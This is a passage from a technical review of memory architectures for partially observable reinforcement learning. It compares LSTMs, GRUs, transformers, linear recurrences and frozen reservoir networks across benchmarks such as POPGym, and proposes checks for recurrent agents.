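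This is the same technique as a positive forget bias in an LSTM, applied across layers instead of time steps. Parisotto and colleagues suggest that it helps because the agent begins almost without memory. It can first learn to react to what it sees, for instance to walk, and only later to remember where it has walked.

| Network | Average score on DMLab-30 | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, three layers | 99.3 | 9.25 |
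| Standard transformer | 5.0 | 28.6 |
| Rescaling moved, no gates | 107.0 | 28.6 |
| Both changes, half width | 111.5 | 22.4 |
| Both changes, full width | 117.6 | 66.4 |

The gated transformer gained most on the tasks that depend on memory. It also did far better than the LSTM in a task where a simulated robot must discover a sequence of floor pads by trial and then repeat it. But every transformer in the table has more than twice as many parameters as the LSTM, and there is no larger LSTM for comparison, so some of the advantage may come from size. The LSTM was easy to train. Over 25 random settings in a maze task, the loss never diverged for the LSTM or the gated transformer, but it diverged in 16% of runs for the ungated transformer with the rescaling moved.

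### Remembering a signal and deciding to look for it

A task can be long in two ways. The agent may have to act on an old observation, or it may have to take an action that pays off only much later. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, defined a length for each. The memory length of a policy is the smallest number of recent steps on which its actions depend. The credit assignment length is the number of steps before the best action starts to show an advantage. If $G_n(\tau_t,a)$ is the expected reward over the next $n$ steps after action $a$, it is the smallest $n$ for which a best action $a^*$ satisfies

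$$G_n(\tau_t,a^*)>G_n(\tau_t,a')\quad\text{for every worse action }a',$$

taken over the worst history the policy meets.

They also proved a bound that makes memory length easier to estimate. If the last $n$ steps predict the next reward and observation as well as the full history does, some optimal policy needs at most $n$ steps of memory. By this measure, many benchmark tasks require only short memory. Tasks with hidden velocities need two steps, and tasks that show only velocities need a few. The pendulum fits this pattern, since three velocities and two torques give its angle.

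Bakker's T-maze requires both long memory and long credit assignment, since a step in the wrong direction isn't penalized until the end. Ni and colleagues separated the two with two new mazes. In the passive maze, the agent sees the signal in its first cell and gets a small, immediate penalty whenever it falls behind a straight walk to the junction. The memory length is the whole episode, but the credit assignment length is one step. In the active maze, the signal is one cell to the left of the start. Going left first carries no penalty, and its benefit comes only at the final turn, so both lengths span the whole episode.

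They trained an LSTM and a transformer with Q-learning, using whole episodes as the context, with ten runs per setting. In the passive maze, the transformer succeeded at every length from 50 to 1,500 steps. The LSTM began to fail at 250 steps, where its return fell below 0.5. An agent that forgot the signal but walked straight to the junction would still average 0.5 by guessing, so forgetting the signal doesn't fully explain the LSTM's failure. This suggests that training was unstable on long sequences, a problem that Luo and colleagues later reduced by lowering the learning rate for the recurrent part. No one has repeated this test with that remedy, so the failure at 250 steps applies to one training method and does not establish a limit of the LSTM itself.

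In the active maze, both networks failed at 250 steps. The transformer reached the junction and evidently could have remembered the signal, but it didn't learn to go and look at the signal first. It outperformed the LSTM at lengths of around 100, and adding layers helped only up to about that length. A better memory doesn't solve this problem, because the agent has nothing to remember until it has made the detour.

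On the robot tasks with hidden positions or velocities, the LSTM usually needed less experience to learn than the transformer did. In a maze task with image observations, the agent sees a colour, collects apples for a long time and must then choose the door of that colour. Neither network did much better than guessing when the delay was long, and about 30% of the LSTM's runs at 1,000 steps broke down with undefined gradients.

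### Linear recurrences

The simplest linear recurrence multiplies each entry of its hidden state by a fixed number and adds the new input:

$$h_t=\Lambda h_{t-1}+Bx_t,\qquad \Lambda=\mathrm{diag}(\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_N).$$

Two steps in a row have the same form as one:

$$h_{t+1}=\Lambda^2h_{t-1}+\big(\Lambda Bx_t+Bx_{t+1}\big).$$

A computer can therefore combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and process 1,024 steps in about ten rounds. An LSTM can't do this because its gates at each step depend, through a sigmoid, on the previous step's output. The method saves time only in training, because observations arrive one at a time when the agent acts.

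The linear recurrent unit, or LRU, writes each multiplier as $\lambda_j=\exp(-e^{\nu_j}+i\varphi_j)$. Its size, $\exp(-e^{\nu_j})$, is always between 0 and 1, so the hidden state cannot explode whatever value training gives $\nu_j$. The angle $\varphi_j$ rotates the entry by the same amount at every step, unlike in the complex-valued memories, where the rotation depends on the observation. The designer can start the entries with a wide range of forgetting times, much as Tallec and Ollivier did with forget biases. The LRU's forgetting doesn't depend on its input, whereas Mamba and other time-varying designs let the input set the multipliers, which brings back something like a forget gate while keeping the parallel computation. In all these networks, ordinary nonlinear layers before and after the recurrence do the rest of the computation.

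One can also turn attention into a linear recurrence. Without the exponential, the network no longer needs every key and value separately. It can add up their products in one matrix,

$$M_t=M_{t-1}+v_t\,\phi(k_t)^\top,$$

and multiply this matrix by the transformed query to read from it. The matrix has a fixed size, so keys that resemble each other interfere. A variant called DeltaNet first reads what the matrix already holds for a key and writes only the difference. Irie and colleagues tested it on the coloured-door task with 750 steps of apple collecting. The transformer did better than DeltaNet, and a hybrid that added ordinary attention over the last 64 steps closed most of the gap. There were only three runs of each, and just one of the three transformers succeeded consistently.

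### The POPGym comparison

By 2023, these designs were beating LSTMs on long sequences in supervised learning. *POPGym* (Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the same held for reinforcement learning by comparing 13 networks on 15 partially observable tasks, including card games, bandits, mazes and control tasks with hidden quantities. Each network had three runs at each of three difficulty levels per task, for a total of more than 1,700 runs, all with PPO. Episode rewards lie between −1 and 1.

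| Network | Average score | Without the maze tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.349 | 0.326 |
| IndRNN, a recurrent network with separate units | 0.259 | 0.302 |
| LSTM | 0.255 | 0.294 |
| Elman network | 0.249 | 0.224 |
| Stacked observations | 0.190 | 0.177 |
| Linear attention | 0.138 | 0.202 |
| No memory | 0.067 | −0.010 |
| S4D, a linear recurrence | −0.180 | −0.119 |

The GRU ranked first overall, and the older recurrent networks beat nearly all the newer ones. Morad and colleagues concluded that results in supervised learning are a poor guide to reinforcement learning and saw little reason to prefer the LSTM to the GRU. But much of the GRU's lead over the LSTM comes from the maze tasks, where a network without memory almost always got the best score. Excluding those tasks shrinks the lead from 0.094 to 0.032.

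S4D's low score also reflects problems in training. Its weights often exploded and the runs crashed, and Morad and colleagues suggest that it needed more tuning. In several games, all 13 networks ended with nearly the same reward, which suggests that PPO was the limiting factor there. The results still influenced later work. *Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory* (2023), which presents a transformer for learning from recorded experience, used PPO with a GRU to collect its POPGym data because this agent had done best.

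Linear recurrences have since become easier to train and now do well on such tasks. RESeL, the agent with the slow encoder, uses one called Mamba. Their success raised the theoretical question of how they can work when the belief update is not linear.

### Why a linear memory can be enough

In May 2026, Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, gave an answer for environments that contain little randomness. Instead of the belief itself, they consider its logarithm. Let $w_t$ hold one number per state, the logarithm of that state's probability up to a constant. Let $\ell(y)$ hold the logarithm of the probability of observation $y$ in each state. Bayes' rule then becomes

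$$w_{t+1}=\log\big(T_{a_t}\,e^{w_t}\big)+\ell(y_{t+1}),$$

with the exponential and logarithm taken entry by entry. The new observation is simply added. Only the first term is nonlinear, because $T_{a_t}$ mixes the probabilities of different states.

Suppose that an action moves every state to a different state with certainty. On a ring of 12 positions, for example, a step clockwise moves each position to the next. The matrix then only reorders the entries, and reordering gives the same result before or after taking logarithms. So

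$$w_{t+1}=P_{a_t}w_t+\ell(y_{t+1}),$$

where $P_{a_t}$ is the reordering. This is a linear recurrence with one entry per state, and it reproduces the belief exactly. The reordering depends on the action, so the recurrence must be time-varying, as in Mamba. An LRU, whose multipliers are fixed, would be enough only if the actions had no influence on the state.

Real moves sometimes fail. For transitions that deviate from a reordering with a probability of order $\varepsilon$, Zhao and colleagues add some forgetting:

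$$w_{t+1}=(1-\delta)\,P_{a_t}w_t+\delta\,\ell(y_{t+1}).$$

They measure how often the largest entry of $w_t$ belongs to the wrong state. If $\delta$ is a suitable constant divided by $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, this error is in the long run at most of the order of

$$\varepsilon\log\frac1\varepsilon .$$

After an unexpected move, the memory takes about $1/\delta$ steps, which is on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, to forget its old estimate. Such moves happen about once in $1/\varepsilon$ steps, so the memory is wrong for a fraction of the time on the order of $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The best nonlinear filter has an error of the same order, although the constants may differ.

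The theorem assumes nearly deterministic moves. When the agent's actions matter, it also assumes that every observation is possible in every state and that no two states produce observations with the same probabilities. New observations then keep correcting the memory, so the memory can forget quite quickly. In a two-state example, the suggested $\delta$ keeps 85% of the memory per step when $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 90% when $\varepsilon=0.001$. A T-maze breaks the assumption that states differ in their observation probabilities, since the corridor looks the same whichever way the signal pointed.

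Zhao and colleagues cite a T-maze as a nearly deterministic benchmark, but walls are a problem even for the exact result. An agent that walks into a wall stays in its cell, and the same action moves an agent from the neighboring cell into that cell. The two states merge, so their probabilities must be added, and the logarithm of the sum is not linear in the logarithms of the two probabilities. The paper handles such mergers only for environments without actions, using an encoder that reads several recent observations and the step number.

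The results also concern what a linear memory can represent, and training may not find such a memory. On the 12-position ring, where moves slipped 5% of the time and overshot another 5%, PPO learned well when it received the hand-built memory of 12 numbers. A trained linear recurrence did worse, even with 256 units. The entries of the exact log-belief became more and more negative during an episode, and training on them was slow and unreliable. Converting them back into probabilities fixed this and gave the best result of all.

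### Recurrent networks that nobody trains

Reservoir computing goes back to around 2001, when Herbert Jaeger described the echo state network. Its recurrent weights are random and fixed, and only an output layer learns. To see why this can work, one can write out the hidden state of an LRU that starts from zero:

$$h_t=\sum_{k\ge0}\Lambda^kBx_{t-k}.$$

Every entry is a fixed mixture of past inputs. An entry with a multiplier of 0.9 reflects roughly the last ten steps, and one with 0.99 reflects roughly the last hundred. If the entries differ enough, a later layer can learn to combine them to extract a particular old input.

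An agent in the T-maze normally has to learn both to store the signal and to use it. From the start, a frozen network stores some information about every input, so the agent only has to learn to use the signal. Hennig and colleagues had already found that a linear readout recovers part of the belief from untrained GRUs.

In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (October 2026) compared trained GRUs and LRUs with versions whose recurrent weights were frozen. They did not test an LSTM. In one task, the agent sees one bit at the first step, then only zeros, and must output the bit at the end. The delays doubled from one test to the next. The trained and frozen GRUs were always right at delays of up to 128 steps, the frozen LRU at up to 256, and the trained LRU at up to 512.

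The other tests used tasks from POPGym, robot control with only positions or only velocities visible, and games observed as images.

| Tasks | LRU, trained | LRU, frozen | GRU, trained | GRU, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPGym, 18 settings | 0.458 | 0.464 | 0.435 | 0.386 |
| Robot control, 7 settings | 831.9 | 791.8 | 842.8 | 772.9 |
| Games observed as images, 4 tasks | 0.624 | 0.694 | 0.676 | 0.643 |

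In robot control, freezing reduced the LRU's return by 5% and the GRU's by 8%. On POPGym, the frozen LRU scored slightly higher on average than the trained one, but that lead depends on just one of the 18 settings. The average obscures large differences between settings, as the scores for a few of them show.

| POPGym setting | LRU, trained | LRU, frozen | GRU, trained | GRU, frozen | No memory |
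|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the first value, medium | −0.50 | −0.18 | 0.66 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| Repeat an earlier value, medium | 1.00 | 0.98 | −0.39 | −0.50 | −0.51 |
| Repeat an earlier value, hard | −0.23 | −0.40 | −0.48 | −0.49 | −0.50 |
| Pole balancing, partly observed, hard | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.17 |

Without the setting in the top row, where the frozen LRU's results varied widely between runs, the trained LRU scores slightly higher than the frozen one, 0.52 to 0.50. In three other settings, based on a card game, every network scored about 0.5, including the one without memory. So the experiment supports the claim that freezing an LRU does little harm on these tasks, but not that it helps. Freezing the GRU reduced its performance on POPGym by 11%.

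Less of the network was frozen here than in classical reservoir computing. The layer that feeds observations into the recurrent unit still learned from gradients passed back through the frozen unit, so training could still influence what went into memory. When Wang and colleagues also froze the layers after each recurrent unit, the LRU's POPGym score fell from 0.464 to 0.392 and the GRU's from 0.386 to 0.341. Freezing the GRU cut the number of trained parameters by 57 to 70%, but the agent still had to run the whole network at every step.

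Some tasks seem to require a trained memory. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by James Mochizuki-Freeman and colleagues in which agents with frozen plain networks and GRUs failed at three counting tasks. This makes sense, because counting requires giving every event the same weight, and a random network gives old events less. A trained LSTM can avoid this by holding its gates close to 1. The October study adds little on this point, since its authors left out POPGym's counting task because of a programming error. They kept the version with images, where the frozen networks' results fluctuated but ended close to those of the trained networks. They also cite a 2019 study in which agents with frozen LSTMs learned tasks that required timing intervals.

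Experiments meant to show that a trained memory is useful should now include a frozen one in the comparison, because beating an agent with no memory shows only that the task needs some record of the past.

### Reasons to keep a gated recurrent network

The clearest advantage of an LSTM or a GRU over a transformer is that its memory doesn't grow. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared a GRU with a transformer that keeps its full history and with their own design, which attends to at most the last 32 steps and summarises everything older in four vectors. They trained all the agents on tasks of at most 500 steps, then ran two of the tasks for 4,000 steps without further training. In one, the agent repeatedly searches a dark room for a key and a door. In the other, it must discover what its controls do and reach three goals in a hidden maze.

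| Measure | GRU | Full-history transformer | Summary memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory per agent after 4,000 steps | 3.1 KB | 24.58 MB | 249.9 KB |
| Doors in the last 500 steps, same room | 40.6 | 28.2 | 46.0 |
| Goals in the last 500 steps, same maze | 19.1 | 0.8 | 26.6 |
| Doors per room after the room changed | 1.6 | 0.8 | 9.4 |
| Goals per 500 steps in the fourth maze | 16.1 | 0.4 | 23.0 |

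The transformer's store is about 8,000 times as large as the GRU's hidden state, and at ten decisions per second it would grow to about 5 GB in a day. An LSTM of the same width would need only 6 KB, twice as much as the GRU, because it carries two vectors instead of one.

The GRU also kept working far beyond its training length, while the transformer almost stopped reaching goals in the maze. The transformer's training hadn't included those positions and history lengths, so this result doesn't show that attention is unsuited to long tasks. At the training length, the transformer was better than the GRU in the maze and slightly worse in the dark room, and both always solved a T-maze with a corridor of 128 cells. On a card-counting task, the transformer answered 99.8% of questions about older cards correctly and the GRU 93.7%. The summary memory beat the GRU on every measure in the table except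 size, so a fixed-size memory doesn't have to be a traditional recurrent network.

Gates that depend on the input are the other reason, and the POPGym scores suggest when they help. In one task, the agent has to repeat the first value it saw, which comes with a marker and is followed by similar unmarked values at every later step. A GRU can open its gate for the marked value and keep it nearly closed afterwards, whereas an LRU forgets at the same rate whatever its input, so the layers before it have to keep the unmarked values out. Wang, He and Jin's agent has two LRUs in a row on these tasks. The first follows a linear layer, which can't selectively block unmarked values. The second follows a nonlinear layer, which could in principle, but by then the first LRU has already mixed marked and unmarked values. That may explain why the trained GRU scored 0.66 at medium difficulty, while the LRU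 did no better than an agent without memory. The opposite case is repeating a value from a fixed number of steps ago. Nothing in the input shows which values to keep, and the task needs a fixed mixture of past values. The LRU solved this task, while the GRU failed.

Forgetting also depends on the input in time-varying linear recurrences such as Mamba, so this argument counts only against time-invariant ones. An LSTM's gates can also respond to what is already in its memory, for example by blocking new content once the memory holds a signal, but none of these comparisons isolates the benefit of this ability.

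Most of the recent evidence in favour of gated networks comes from tests of the GRU. Neither of the two October 2026 studies included an LSTM, and in POPGym the LSTM did worse than the GRU. However, the LSTM did well against the transformer on robot tasks with hidden quantities and, unlike the GRU, it can count without a built-in limit.

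## From 2022: when memory is unnecessary or does harm

An agent can do worse with a memory than without one, even when the task hides something it needs, as in POPGym's maze tasks. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) gives a clearer example. In its game Skittles, the agent has to dodge falling blocks, and each block has a 50% chance of being invisible at each step. On the easy level, a network without memory scored 0.41. A GRU scored 0.50, but five of the seven memory networks scored only 0.27 to 0.39.

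### What a memory costs

An agent with memory has to learn more from the same rewards. Besides learning how to act on what it sees, it has to learn what to store, and the meaning of its hidden state keeps changing as it learns. Until the hidden state holds something useful, it is an extra input that the rest of the agent must learn to ignore.

A history also contains many more coincidences than a single observation does. Suppose an agent has played ten episodes, some good and some bad. A random yes-or-no feature of its input has a 1 in 512 chance of separating the good episodes from the bad ones perfectly. With ten such features, the chance that at least one does is 2%. With 1,000, which a long history can easily contain, it is 86%. More experience soon removes such coincidences. After 30 episodes, the chance with 1,000 features is about 1 in 500,000.

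But more experience doesn't remove regularities that the agent's own behaviour creates. Suppose an agent always passes a red door ten steps before it reaches the goal. The door predicts the reward as well as the agent's current position does, and the training data doesn't show which of the two the critic should use. If a blocked corridor forces the agent onto another route, a critic that relies on the door will get the value wrong, even if the agent can observe its own exact position.

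A single odd observation can also have a lasting effect. A camera glitch misleads a memoryless agent for one step and an agent with a four-observation window for four steps. In an LSTM with forget gates close to 1, traces of the glitch can stay in the memory cell for hundreds of steps.

### The same games with and without hidden information

Wang and colleagues built ten games in two versions each to separate these harms from the benefits of memory. The rules, rewards and image format are the same, but one version shows everything relevant and the other hides part of it. In Navigator, for example, the agent has to reach a treasure and avoid explosives. In the partially observable version, it sees the treasure and the explosives only at the first step.

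Let $J$ be an agent's average return. They define two differences:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{memory bias}&=J_{\text{full}}(\text{with memory})-J_{\text{full}}(\text{without memory}),\\
\text{observability gap}&=J_{\text{full}}(\text{with memory})-J_{\text{partial}}(\text{with memory}).
\end{aligned}$$

A negative bias means that the memory made the agent worse at a game that doesn't require one. The gap is what the agent loses when it has to work out the hidden part for itself. It follows that

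$$J_{\text{partial}}(\text{with memory})=J_{\text{full}}(\text{without memory})+\text{bias}-\text{gap},$$

so two networks can get the same score for different reasons. Gated DeltaNet, a relative of DeltaNet, averaged 0.469 in the partially observable games, and a simplified GRU called MinGRU averaged 0.471. Gated DeltaNet had a gap 0.090 smaller, but its bias was 0.091 worse, and the two differences cancelled out.

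The average bias was negative for all seven memory networks, although each had a direct connection that let the agent bypass its memory. Results varied a lot from game to game, as the returns for the GRU show.

| Game and level | No memory, full view | GRU, full view | GRU, partial view | No memory, partial view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineSweeper, easy | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Navigator, hard | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.38 | −0.07 |
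| Skittles, hard | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| NoisyPole, hard | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Tetris, easy | −0.23 | −0.99 | −0.98 | −0.23 |

In Skittles, hiding the blocks lowered the memoryless agent's score by 0.42, and the GRU recovered only 0.07 of this. NoisyPole, a pole-balancing game with random disturbances, shows why the comparison with the full view matters. The GRU beat the memoryless network by 0.31 with the partial view and by 0.25 with the full view, so most of its partial-view lead must come from something other than remembering.

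The Tetris result is doubtful, although it looks like the strongest case against memory. In the partially observable version, blocks become invisible once they land, yet the memoryless agent's reported scores are identical in both versions at all three levels, including the standard deviations. Separate training runs would rarely agree so exactly, so the table may contain an error.

Wang and colleagues also varied the size of the memory in two games. Extra recurrent layers tended to make the bias worse, while a larger hidden state tended to reduce the gap.

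### Tracing a decision back to earlier observations

To find out which observations affect a decision, Wang and colleagues used backpropagation through time on trained agents. The derivative of the Q-values at step $n$ with respect to an earlier observation $y_t$ measures how much a small change in that observation would alter them. Dividing by the total over all steps gives each observation's share:

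$$\delta(t)=\frac{\sum_a\big\lVert\partial Q(h_n,a)/\partial y_t\big\rVert_1}{\sum_{i=0}^{n}\sum_a\big\lVert\partial Q(h_n,a)/\partial y_i\big\rVert_1}.$$

They averaged these shares over many episodes and divided each episode into thirds. When the agent sees everything relevant, the correct value depends only on the current observation, so the whole share should fall in the last third. But in every game, observations from the first two thirds had a significant share, which Wang and colleagues call value smearing. It also appeared when they set the discount factor to zero, so that the network had to predict only the next reward. PPO and DQN agents showed similar patterns.

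Old observations can have a large share of the total effect even when each one matters little. If the current observation has 100 times the effect of each of 200 earlier ones, the earlier ones still account for two thirds of the total. Changing a single observation and measuring the result is therefore more informative. Wang and colleagues added noise to one image in recorded episodes and ran the trained network over the altered record. In pole balancing with an LRU, the noisy image could still change the network's top-ranked action 50 and even 100 steps later.

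The image-processing layers might have caused this by reacting badly to noise. To rule that out, the researchers shuffled the first few images of an episode, so each image was normal but came at the wrong time. This also changed later decisions. They also found such effects in a transformer and in a PPO agent with a GRU, but did not test an LSTM.

These examples show that old disturbances can matter, but not how much they reduce reward, because the agent in a recorded episode can't act on its altered preferences. They are compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that small disturbances to a hidden state mostly die out, because a noisy image is a large disturbance, unlike anything in training.

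### Tasks that memory can improve

If a task hardly needs memory, comparing recurrent networks on it mostly measures something other than memory. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, August 2025) proposes a test for this. It calls a task memory-improvable if an agent with more information about the state does better than one with less, while the algorithm, network size and other factors stay roughly the same.

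The floor is the score of a memoryless agent with the ordinary observations, and the ceiling is the score of an agent with the extra information. If exploration is the main obstacle, the extra information may not help either, leaving little or no gap between the two scores. In the T-maze, the gap is the reward for the correct turn minus the average reward for guessing.

In the game Battleship, the agent fires at hidden ships and learns only whether its last shot hit. Even an agent with perfect memory could not match one that sees the ships, so a fairer performance ceiling is the score of an agent that sees a chart of all its past hits and misses. A perfect memory would contain the same information as the chart.

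Tao and colleagues also show that other factors can hide the effect of memory. In robot tasks with hidden positions or velocities, recurrent agents often beat memoryless agents that saw the full state, for example on Ant and Walker with only positions visible. Memory can't contain more relevant information than the full state, so the recurrent network must have had some other advantage. For the velocity-only Walker and HalfCheetah, the researchers therefore also gave a recurrent network to the full-state agent that set the performance ceiling. Wider networks improved results on the velocity-only Walker, and running 256 copies of a maze in parallel instead of 64 generally improved results in the maze.

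Their benchmark, POBAX, has eleven tasks, including a short T-maze, Battleship, mazes, robots observed through velocities or single images, and a survival game with the player's inventory hidden. They tuned three kinds of PPO agent with memory, two using a GRU and one a transformer, and trained each 30 times per task. By their account, all three scored between the floor and the ceiling. They show the gaps as learning curves and don't give a number for each task.

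Some of the ceilings don't meet the condition that other factors stay the same. In Battleship, the ceiling is the average score of a programmed strategy that computes the belief, not of a trained agent, so the gap may partly reflect the difficulty of learning to play well. The paper left out a third, larger maze because it also required difficult exploration for a rare reward.

### A simple record against an LSTM

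A designer who knows what the agent has to remember can store it directly. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (Simon, Libin and Mees, 2025) compared this approach with learned memories. The agents tested the security of simulated computer networks with five to eight machines. Each observation contained only the result of the last action, so an agent had to remember what it had found earlier.

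All five agents used PPO. One had no memory, one received a stack of observations, one had an LSTM and one a transformer. The fifth received the latest observation and a running record of everything it had discovered:

$$m_t=\max(m_{t-1},y_t),$$

with the maximum taken entry by entry. Since a discovered fact is a positive number and an unknown one is zero, the record never loses a fact.

The agent with the record earned the most reward and converged after about one million training steps. The transformer needed two million, and the other three agents needed four million. The agents with the record, the stack and the transformer learned to finish an episode in 15 to 20 steps, while the LSTM agent took almost twice as many. Too little tuning probably doesn't explain the LSTM's poor result, because each method had 250 trials of up to five million steps. The best stack held only eight observations.

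Simon and colleagues give no training times, but they trained the transformer on data-centre graphics chips (Nvidia A100s and H100s) and the other agents on ordinary processors.

The record is a recurrent memory with an update rule that the designers chose in advance. An LSTM could approximate this rule by keeping its forget gates near 1, but it would have to learn to do so from rewards. The rule works because facts about a network stay true for the whole episode. If a machine could shut down mid-episode, the record would still list it as available. The experiment is therefore good evidence for storing known facts directly, but not for replacing an LSTM when nobody knows in advance which facts matter or when they go out of date.

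Simon and colleagues also used just four fixed networks to train the agent with the record. It earned a reward of 195 on those, but did very badly on 100 new ones. When every training episode had a newly generated network, it earned 167 on both training and test networks. They suggest that the agent trained on four networks had memorised which actions followed which sequences of observations. They did not repeat this test with the memoryless agent, so it isn't clear how much the memory contributed.

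### Checks for a recurrent agent

A memoryless agent is the simplest baseline, but it needs as much tuning as the recurrent one. On the Unitree H1, a simulated humanoid robot, Leeftink and colleagues scored 77.9 with a policy given only a single observation. Earlier work had reported about 30 for such a policy, and almost any form of memory would have looked useful compared with that score.

Testing short observation windows of several lengths shows whether a task needs more than the last few steps. On the same robot, a window of eight observations raised the score to 99.1, but a window of 16 gave a lower score that varied strongly between runs. In *NFQ2.0* (2025), a study of pole balancing, one observation was not enough, two were enough, and windows of 4 to 12 gave similar results. If an LSTM only matches a policy that uses such a window, its score is not evidence of a long memory.

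A window that fails is harder to interpret, because providing the history doesn't ensure that training uses it. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a task in which an agent has to reach five beacons. A hand-written rule that read only the newest observation succeeded in all 300 test episodes, but PPO failed to learn such a rule from windows of 1, 20 or 60 observations. The order of the input entries changed at every step, which an ordinary network handles badly. In *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026), PPO with 32 stacked observations did no better than memoryless PPO, although an earlier program by the same researchers had found a benefit.

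Giving the same recurrent network the full state tests whether hidden information is the obstacle. If this agent also fails, the problem is more likely exploration or training. If it succeeds where the partially observing agent fails, the memory is the likely weakness. The comparison should also include a memoryless agent with the full state, because it reveals advantages like the GRU's in NoisyPole.

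*Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026) tests whether a trained agent relies on its memory, using a robot that defends a goal in air hockey. When the robot lost sight of the puck for 400 milliseconds, a recurrent policy saved 96.9% of shots, compared with 99.6% without the interruption. A memoryless PPO policy fell from 90.7% to 33.3%. In a separate run, resetting the recurrent policy's hidden state at the start of each interruption reduced its saves from 96.0% to 50.2%. The reset may exaggerate the effect, because the policy may never have had an empty memory in the middle of a shot before, but a drop this large is strong evidence that the policy used its memory.

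Tests for harmful dependence on history should run in the live environment. The experimenter can corrupt one observation, then measure the lost reward and count the steps until the agent's actions match those of an undisturbed copy. An agent with a short observation window is a useful comparison here, because the bad observation leaves its input after a known number of steps. Episodes several times longer than those in training show whether errors build up, and newly generated environments show whether the agent has memorised particular sequences.
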